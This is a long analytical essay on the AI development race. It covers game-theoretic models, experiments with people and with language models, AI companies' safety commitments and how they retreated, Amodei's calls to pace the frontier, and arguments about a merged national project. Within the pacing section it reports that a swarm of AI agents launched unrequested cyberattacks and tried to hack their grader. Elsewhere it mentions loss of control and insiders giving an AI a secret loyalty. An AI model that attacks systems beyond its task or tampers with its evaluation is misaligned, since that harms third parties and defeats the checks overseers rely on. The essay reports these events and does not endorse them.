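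Another of their examples shows how much depends on trust. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If the United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, it builds, because that is the smaller risk. It would hold back only if it put the chance that China will build below 10 percent, so Katzke and Futerman place their hopes in mutual verification.

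Their argument is weaker for the domestic danger, which is concentrated power. This is a loss to the country, but the people who run a national project might not see it that way, since they would hold the power.

### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate when self-interest would favour a moratorium on superintelligence work. In their model, two states each choose between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and each state loses C in a catastrophe.

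Suppose the states are equally capable and a small advantage usually decides the race. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance to 82 percent, which is worth the risk unless C is above about 1.6. If its rival is racing, a state will pause only if C is above about 8.9. This second threshold is so high because pausing alone cuts the state's chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent but lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 percent, since the rival will probably win.

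Both states race below 1.6 and pause above 8.9. Between those values, they face a trust dilemma. The thresholds fall if a state loses less by coming second, dropping to about 0.8 and 5.9 if a safe loser still gets 0.3.

An uneven race can end with only one side holding back. Suppose the stronger state would win 88 percent of races in which both states made the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the stronger state pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the weaker one races because cutting corners is its best chance of winning.

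Anyone who thinks human extinction would be far more than nine times as bad as winning would be good should expect both of the equally matched states to pause. But Roussel and colleagues accept that competition still dominates, and stress that governments act on the cost they perceive. They argue that this perceived cost is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that governments began to found in 2023. Their evidence shows growing concern, but it doesn't show that any government ranks the danger above the gains from winning.

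### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion: the size of a shared catastrophe does nothing to deter the race. Two players each decide whether to deploy AGI first, as the leader, or let the other do so. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, all of which goes to the leader. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each player D. The leader also pays an investment cost I. The expected payoffs are

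Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out, and leading beats following whenever V exceeds I/π. But deployment is worth the risk only if the leader's payoff is positive, which requires V to exceed (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

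Suppose that π is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 1,000. The players rush to deploy once V exceeds 12.5, although deployment is worth the risk only above 262.5. At a V of 100, the leader expects to lose 130 and the follower 200, so each would rather lead, even though both would lose nothing if neither deployed. Doubling D raises the upper limit to 512.5 and leaves the lower one at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range of V in which players rush to deploy when the risk isn't worth taking.

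Matters get worse if each player thinks it is the more careful one. In this example, a player that gives its own system a 0.85 probability of being safe, and its rival's 0.8, sees an extra benefit of 50 in going first. This benefit grows with D, so players may hurry more the more they fear a catastrophe.

Tan proposes changing the payoffs. A developer could put up a deposit that it would lose if it deployed without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice D to align the developer's choice with both players' interests, which Tan concedes is impossible if D is the loss from global ruin. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize. In the example above, the follower would need about 49 percent of it. But a winner with overwhelming power could refuse to share, so this remedy requires a promise that the loser can believe in advance.

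### Why the models disagree

| Model | Prediction | Assumption that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | Racing, pacing or either, depending on the danger | Firms see each other's progress and can respond |
| Katzke and Futerman | Restraint if each state trusts the other | Racing alone is almost as bad as racing together |
| Roussel and colleagues | A pause if a catastrophe would be costly enough | A pause makes a state's own work safe but not its rival's |
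| Tan | Racing, however costly the catastrophe | The rival will deploy anyway |

Tan's assumption is the most restrictive, because it removes the possibility that nobody deploys. In a nuclear stand-off, a side that waits can survive, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Waiting does not protect Tan's players in this way. Tan also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, in which both sides choose before the race begins. In that model, restraint becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of arriving first.

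The assumption that fits best probably depends on how far the race has gone. One developer's restraint may achieve little if a rival is certain to deploy within weeks, but if deployment is years away, developers have time to watch and respond to each other. Tan partly agrees, arguing that reliable monitoring would calm the early stages but could set off a sprint near the end, when the laggard sees it is about to lose.

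### An experiment with people

All these models assume that players calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the choices of 338 in their main tests. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6.

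The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the proportion of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment.

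When the maximum risk of a setback was 90 percent, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 units each from a nine-round race, compared with 59 each if both always chose Safe. The temptation to choose Unsafe was still strong, because a player who did so once in nine rounds against a rival who never did would win the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of a setback.

Participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time with the 10 percent maximum and 56 percent with either the 60 or the 90 percent maximum. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but the difference was negligible, at 0.03 standard deviations. They had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, which they measured with a choice between gambles, would affect their play, but they found no such effect.

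The treatment with the 10 percent maximum differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. But the researchers added this treatment later, and 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment. The lower risk may not be the only cause of the difference.

The rival's previous move was the best predictor of an Unsafe choice. The odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. This fits the models in which both racing and restraint are stable, because players who copy each other can get stuck in either.

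People who had fallen behind also chose Unsafe more often, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step behind was associated with about 34 percent higher odds of an Unsafe choice. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) in an analysis that ignored participants' first-round choices. When the participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, being further behind was associated with slightly lower odds of an Unsafe choice. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and they caution against interpreting them as causal.

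### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the two-player game with seven language models, most of them small and cheap. In the first five rounds, Unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time, and people chose it 56 percent.

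Individual people differed from one another much more than repeated runs of one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the records of play into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human participants, while every run of Claude Opus 5 fell into just two. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54 percent, but half of its runs fitted none of the patterns.

The models also responded to different things. The rival's previous move best predicted the choices of people and Claude Sonnet 5, whereas the gap between the players best predicted those of GPT-5-nano. As the maximum risk rose from 10 to 90 percent, Gemini 3 Flash cut its Unsafe choices from 100 to 54 percent, a far larger change than people made. Changing the instructions to describe the company's executive as very fond of risk rather than very cautious had an even stronger effect, raising Unsafe choices by 50 to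 98 percentage points among the models tested this way. People's measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference to their choices.

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in larger groups. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as the group grew. But there were only ten races for each combination of model, group size and risk level, and adding players also changed the payments in each round. The results therefore neither support nor undermine the prediction that more competitors make a race more dangerous.

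In these larger groups, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. When it was instructed to be fond of risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect the reversal is partly mechanical, because a player that often chooses Unsafe tends to get ahead. The same problem complicates any attempt to infer from such records whether falling behind makes players reckless.

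It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues gave a detailed comprehension test to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It was right 97 percent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 percent of the time when updating the state of the race and 17 percent when calculating expected payoffs. If a model cannot keep track of the race, its choices may look sensible, but it is not making them by weighing risk against reward.

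### What laboratory games can show about companies

A laboratory game lets researchers set the rewards and risks and record how players respond to a rival. The human experiment gives fairly good evidence that people often respond to a rival's unsafe choices with unsafe choices of their own, whatever their general attitude to risk. It cannot show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group of people who developed the technology alone.

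The experiment does not test shared danger either. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, and losers kept their earnings from each round, so nobody had to fear a disaster caused by a rival. That fear could restrain the players in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but it fails to restrain them in Tan's.

Companies also face conditions that the game leaves out. Participants spent about 20 minutes playing for a few pounds, knew the exact odds of a setback and could not negotiate. An AI company does not know the odds, and it has investors, regulators, a reputation and employees who may resign. Some of these differences would make restraint easier and others harder, so the 56 percent figure does not show how often companies cut corners. The language models' choices are even weaker evidence of what companies would do, unless companies let such systems decide how fast to develop AI.

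Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns to the game. A version where one setback ruined both players and each saw the other's choices only after a delay would test Fudenberg and Koh's predictions more directly.

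## What developers have done when restraint was costly

The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment risked a couple of pounds by holding back. AI companies have far more at stake, and several have put in writing what they would do if safety and competition conflicted. Their record is evidence of whether a developer restrains itself when its rivals may not, but only where restraint required the developer to give something up. A company that postpones a model it could not have finished on time anyway gives up nothing, and a promise whose conditions have never arisen is untested.

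### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it was worried about a late-stage race to AGI with no time for precautions. It said that if a project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

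If every developer had made this promise and kept it, the race would have ended with one project in front and the others working for it. OpenAI later used the clause to reassure people about its motives. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the clause, along with the cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure that gives the company good incentives.

In 2018 OpenAI was a young non-profit research organisation, so stepping aside would have meant giving up a research programme. By April 2026 it was a company worth about $800 billion. That month it published new principles that do not mention stepping aside (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*). OpenAI now expects to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, which would be joint restraint. The Charter was still on its website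 in June 2026, so OpenAI had not formally withdrawn the clause on stepping aside.

OpenAI may already have had a rival that qualified under the clause. In September 2026, Karpf judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race, and OpenAI went on competing. This was not clearly a breach, because OpenAI alone decides whether a rival shares its values and how close AGI is, and the clause gives little guidance when several companies are nearly level. This record does not show whether OpenAI would have kept its promise in a clear case. But OpenAI left the promise out of its principles once keeping it would have been very expensive, as one would expect from time inconsistency.

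### Promises that depend on rivals

Other safety policies deal openly with the possibility that competitors will do less. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company revised in April 2025, sets out the safeguards that a dangerous model needs. A model has "High" capability if it would significantly increase an existing danger of severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could create a new kind of danger. If OpenAI confirms that a rival has released such a model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements in that area on three conditions:

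- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It announces the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's and shares information to show this.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI's stood at 80, and a careless rival released a model at 30. The third condition would let OpenAI drop to 31. Another company with the same clause could do the same, so the most careless developer would in effect set the standard for all three. The first condition might prevent this, but OpenAI applies it only to its own decision. Once a rival's model offers dangerous help, each company may judge that its own model would add little danger, even if several such models together would add a lot.

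Google has described the same problem but has not given itself as explicit an exception. In February, Google DeepMind (2025) called the security of advanced models a collective-action problem, because one company's precautions are worth much less to society if the others do not match them. The September 2025 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* adds that some measures would protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". Google could easily cite that passage to justify doing less if others do less, though the passage does not say that it will.

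Google's next revision, version 3.1 of April 17, 2026, made the policy stricter in some respects, so competition does not always push policies in the same direction. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new "tracked" capability levels and a higher security standard, but finds that the policy still relies on Google's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

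Anthropic made the largest retreat. Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it would not train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a commitment to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) repeats the company's argument that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If a careful developer paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research, which could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused. Gan's model does not support a claim this strong, because in it one developer's restraint still reduces the danger, though by much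 less than a common rule would. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive as saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave another reason besides competition, which was that its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but nor could it show that the risk was high. Some of the safeguards that later models would have needed might also have been impossible for one company to build. For example, the research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the security services.

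A developer without rivals would have had the same difficulties, but it could have waited for better tests and security. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others did not, had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers considered this a broken commitment, and that some concluded that AI companies' safety promises are worthless.

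The new policy replaced the general promise with ones that depend on what competitors do. The first two promises in the table apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines roughly as those that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads, and no rival will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
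| Every rival at this level can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay if necessary |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | Nothing specific |

The last row describes the race that most people worry about. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy does not cover, and it revised the text on April 2, 2026, to make this clearer. But this leaves the decision to Anthropic's judgement.

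The other rows resemble the pacing strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which each firm holds back as long as the other does. The resemblance is weaker on information, because Anthropic requires "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors before the first two promises apply, and competitors often keep their best models secret. Two companies with identical policies could both race because neither could see that the other was ready to stop.

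### A lost customer and a weaker model

In the same month that it dropped its promise to pause, Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted military use of its AI, Desmarais reports, and accepted large and immediate consequences. The administration labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. On February 28, OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Department of War.

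This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes hold back when a rival is ready to take its place. But the government soon had another supplier, which shows how little a lone refusal may achieve. Some users boycotted ChatGPT and switched to Claude, and by April investors valued Anthropic about as highly as OpenAI, though for many reasons besides this one. When customers notice and admire a refusal, the business they bring can offset part of what the company loses. Unlike a pause, a refusal also leaves the company free to develop its next model as fast as before.

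The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026, to make the model harder to misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had.

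Moonshot had a particular reason for caution because it published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, in November. A company cannot take weights back once people have downloaded them, so removing the knowledge beforehand was one of the few precautions that could still work after the release. The case is still useful because Moonshot measured what it gave up and had competitors that might not do the same. But it limited one dangerous skill and did not slow its overall progress, so its choice is weak evidence of whether it would accept falling further behind.

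### The call for a slower race

The most important test so far began in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build its successors, which is called recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of AI agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had also tried to hack the system grading them.

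Amodei feared that a similar swarm might, in as little as six months to a year, be able to hijack computers across the whole internet and use them as one network, known as a botnet. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

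1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

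Anthropic committed only to the first step. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy and may be embarrassed, but it can keep developing at full speed. The second and third steps would slow both it and its rivals. Amodei was therefore asking for a common rule while keeping Anthropic free to race until there was one. A developer in Gan's model would want the same thing, so the essay cannot show whether Amodei was being especially public-spirited.

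Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, responded favourably, according to Karpf. Their support required no sacrifice from them as long as no rule existed. But it suggests that the leaders of competing companies saw some benefit in slowing down together, which would not be true if each expected to gain from the race.

Within a week, on September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law, which protects customers from deals between competitors, so that companies could discuss safety. Altman had said that safety work did not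 need to wait for an exemption.

The suit does not prove that the companies agreed on anything, but it suggests that antitrust risk, along with each company's wish to get ahead, may help explain the lack of joint restraint. Antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from agreeing to produce less or to improve their products more slowly, and a court could see a pact to pace AI in much the same way. If a government imposed the same limit by law, it would remove most of this difficulty.

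Instead, the White House obtained voluntary promises. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29 provides for four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by company boards. The administration was considering whether to make the terms binding. Basu (2026) summed up the arrangement as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

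The Accord had no deadlines until December. On December 3, the White House announced that the six signatories had until the end of the month to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. It is too early to say whether the companies will comply. Even full compliance would reveal little about costly restraint, because the signatories all bear similar expenses and none has to slow down. Gan's model predicts no effect on the race for the same reasons.

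### What the evaluators found

Anthropic carried out the step it had promised. In October it agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), published in November, estimates that the company's rate of improvement on well-specified tasks was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

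Anthropic was therefore speeding up even though its chief executive wanted a slower race. This broke no promise, since the company had not yet committed to slowing down. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and is unlikely to have wanted that finding, so letting the evaluators in was more than a gesture. But Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Competition therefore limited how much the public could learn, even from a promise that Anthropic kept.

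The acceleration also matters under Anthropic's own policy, in which a doubling of the rate of progress is one sign that it has reached the "highly capable" level. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power together normally had the effect of multiplying compute by 9 in a year, the doubled rate would multiply it by 81. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic has observed or expects, provided that automating research plausibly explains much of it.

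On November 10, in an amended filing for its share sale, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The promises in the table then required it to delay if it had a clear lead and could not yet show that it had contained the risk. OpenAI and Google were close behind, so Anthropic could reasonably deny having such a lead. The policy therefore probably left it free to continue at the stage of development for which it had written its strictest promises.

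### What Anthropic gave up in November

Anthropic nevertheless announced some restraint of its own on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), its chief executive outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, prevent full recursive self-improvement and pace the frontier. He also described what the company was already doing voluntarily. The main measures, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), were these:

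- Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest.
- It will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build more capable ones.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the full internal use of one of them.

The postponement is the clearest case so far of a leading developer choosing to slow down while its rivals were free to continue. Amodei said no accident or security breach had prompted it, and that the company would wait longer if its safety work was not ready by January. Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It did this within weeks of selling shares to the public, when investors had strong reason to want the next model soon.

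How much Anthropic gave up is hard to judge because only Anthropic knows how ready it was to start in November. As a rough guide, under Gan's illustrative figures, if three developers were level and one arrived six weeks late, its chance of winning the commercial prize would fall from 33.3 to about 31 percent. That loss matters to a company with so much to win, but it is not ruinous. A developer that believes it is ahead may expect to lose less.

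The waiting period is a much weaker measure. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for a law that would bind everyone, and the period Anthropic adopted is between a sixth and a quarter as long. The gap gives some idea of how much more restraint a developer will accept when its rivals must accept it too. Amodei called the shorter period an experiment and said it might grow.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds Anthropic's offer to pace the frontier hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had understood Amodei to be proposing a slowdown to 50. He now thinks 85 would be more accurate, and he considers stopping the car the only safe choice.

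Häggström considers a case in which six more generations of Claude lead to dangerously capable AI. Waiting 14 days with each generation would add up to 12 weeks, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add up to about 12 to 18 months. Only the longer waits come close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Even these totals probably overstate the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model during each wait.

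Pausing releases costs Anthropic sales and keeps new models away from people who might misuse them, but it does not by itself slow the work inside the company. If internal progress continued, rivals would find it harder to tell how far ahead Anthropic was, which makes mutual restraint more difficult in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### The race to the top

Amodei's wider defence of Anthropic is that a company can change how its rivals compete. In a "race to the top", one developer adopts a responsible practice, and others copy it because they would otherwise lose staff, customers or public trust. He argues that the market can reward safety as well as speed if at least one serious competitor shows that a safer way of working is possible. This is different from arguing that Anthropic should hurry to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

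Recruitment is his best example. Many people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he reports, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Talented researchers are scarce, so a company that ignores their views quickly puts itself at a disadvantage.

The history of safety policies gives the argument some support. Anthropic adopted its first safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic also built filters to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because its policy required them, and some competitors introduced similar ones. It is hard to know what would have happened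 without Anthropic, since every company faced the same public concern. But it is plausible that Anthropic raised the standard for its competitors and that governments then turned a voluntary practice into a requirement.

These practices are all visible, easy to copy and fairly cheap. Anthropic found that it could introduce the weapons safeguards on its own at reasonable cost, but warned that this might not be true of stronger ones. A rival that copies a filter catches up in safety. Slowing down is harder to spread, because rivals gain ground by refusing to do it. Companies can also copy each other's exceptions. OpenAI added its clause about careless competitors ten months before Anthropic made its own promises depend on what competitors do.

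Amodei also admits that the race to the top works best for the leading company, because others pay most attention to it, but that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top, and drawing others into both races. Since Amodei accepts that his strategy also works to some extent from second place, Mowshowitz doubts that the extra influence from leading is worth the extra speed. Whether it is depends on how dangerous one thinks the technology is. Spreading good practice could justify a somewhat faster race if careful engineering can make the risk very small, as Amodei believes, but not if even the best current practice is far from adequate, as Mowshowitz believes.

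Karpf objects that the leading company has the most to gain from setting the pace. A limit that applies to everyone tends to keep companies in their current positions, and a law requiring the tests Anthropic already runs would cost its competitors more than it costs Anthropic. Amodei presented pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale of shares. He also doubts that outside evaluators can restrain a company without government enforcement.

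The February rewrite of Anthropic's policy supports Karpf's prediction, and the November postponement counts modestly against it. His argument about motives is a stronger objection to letting the leading company write a limit than to the limit itself, which can benefit the leader and still make everyone safer. If the leading company chooses the pace, it will be tempted to protect its lead, and it can change its mind when a rival gets close. Karpf would instead have public authorities set the rules and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

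## What changes when one body is put in charge

If companies will slow down only a little while their rivals can continue, a government could merge them into one project. Forethought's 2024 analysis considers how such a merger among Western developers would affect racing at home, racing with China, security against theft and the concentration of power. Forethought's best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, but its strongest conclusion is that nobody should be confident either way.

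### Racing at home

A merged project would have no Western competitor to beat, although teams inside it might still race one another. A government could also restrain separate companies through regulation. Competition can improve safety too, as in Amodei's "race to the top" or when companies look for faults in each other's systems. Forethought therefore expects less racing under one project, but "maybe not a lot less".

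This comparison assumes competent regulation, but two years later the United States still has no binding limit on the speed of development. A merger might therefore reduce domestic racing by more than Forethought expected. However, a government that failed to regulate several companies might also fail to run one project carefully. Forethought similarly says that good versions of both arrangements depend on the government doing its job well.

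### Racing between countries

If Western developers pooled their computing power, they would probably progress faster and extend their lead over China. They could then use part of that lead to work on safety. A country that is 12 months ahead can slow down for longer than one that is three months ahead, so a bigger lead could reduce the pressure to rush.

China might respond by merging its own developers, perhaps more efficiently than the West, and the West's lead might then stay the same or shrink. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow the Western project. China might also try to hold it back, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Forethought considers the net effect unclear but guesses that the race would intensify.

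The reason for the merger also matters, because a government that created the project to beat China would find it hard to justify a pause near the end. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The news site MeriTalk reported that this was the top recommendation of 32. A project founded for that purpose might end the race between American companies, but only by committing the whole country to a larger race with China.

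Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* shows how much a foreign rival could matter by adding a second country to the takeoff model. This follower starts six months behind and races at full speed. If both countries race, the probability of catastrophe is 80 percent. With no foreign rival, keeping to the common rule's pace lowers that probability to 6 percent, but at that pace the follower would overtake the leading country after about 14 months.

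At the safest steady pace that keeps it in front, the leader puts 2.5 percent of its compute into capability research. The probability of catastrophe is then 57 percent, and more than half of that risk comes from the follower's systems, which the leader doesn't control. One body in charge of a single country would therefore achieve only about a third of the improvement that the model predicts when there is no foreign rival. The leader could lower the probability to 41 percent by increasing safety research to 25 percent of its compute.

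### The dangers of a national race

Rendall and colleagues warn that a country that races to superintelligence could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of what it builds. People who call for a national project can easily overlook the risk of losing, but at most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race.

Uncertainty about who is stronger could lead to war. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but AI capabilities are hard to measure, so two governments might each expect to win. If a rival's systems began to improve themselves rapidly, a government might also fear that it had little time to act. Rendall and colleagues see two reasons to doubt that it would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and both leading countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis,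 and a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage.

A race also leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety. If the winner then lost control of a superintelligence, both countries would suffer.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that these dangers were a reason to race. A country with a healthy lead could give up part of it to get safety right and could negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan requires China not to attack while it falls behind, and then either to accept American terms or to lose a conflict without doing more damage than the United States can bear. The plan also requires an American government that wants to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little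 sign of that in the Trump administration. Even if the plan worked, a monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power in the United States.

The national project might also create the rival it was meant to beat. Rendall and colleagues find that most talk of a race to superintelligence comes from the United States, much of it from technology companies with an interest in the outcome. China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe this talk. Katzke and Futerman describe this kind of trust dilemma between states.

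### Security against theft

A merged project would probably have fewer systems to guard, though if it grew large enough, it might have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies had combined. It could use the government's best security, but a government could instead provide strong security to several companies or require it of them. A merged project would also be a more valuable target, so foreign intelligence services might attack it earlier and with more effort.

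Forethought considers it unclear whether a merger would make AI models harder to steal overall. It thinks a merger is more likely to protect them from less skilled thieves than from China, which is highly skilled and would have an even stronger motive to steal them.

The number of targets favours a merger more than this verdict suggests, because a thief who wants a leading model needs to break into only one of the competing companies. Suppose a thief has a 40 percent chance of success against a merged project and a 25 percent chance against each of three companies, with independent results. A thief who tries all three companies has a 58 percent chance of getting at least one model, so the merged project would be safer overall, even though it would be easier to break into than any one of the companies.

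### More concentrated power

Forethought is most confident about the effect on power. A merged project would have more resources than any one company has now, and no Western rival with the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. This would make it easier for insiders to give the AI a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to favour a small group.

People outside the project would also lose access to the best AI. Competing companies have a strong reason to sell good systems soon, cheaply and widely, whereas a sole project could keep its best systems for itself. The project and the government would probably grow closer too, because a president can pay much more attention to one project than to five. The country would then have fewer independent centres of power.

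Good design could reduce these problems. The project could let many companies adapt its models and sell access to them, and the law could forbid the project from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Forethought thinks a merger could concentrate power slightly or massively, depending on such choices. Forethought guessed that a merger would be harmful, mainly because it had seen no plan that came close to being robust enough.

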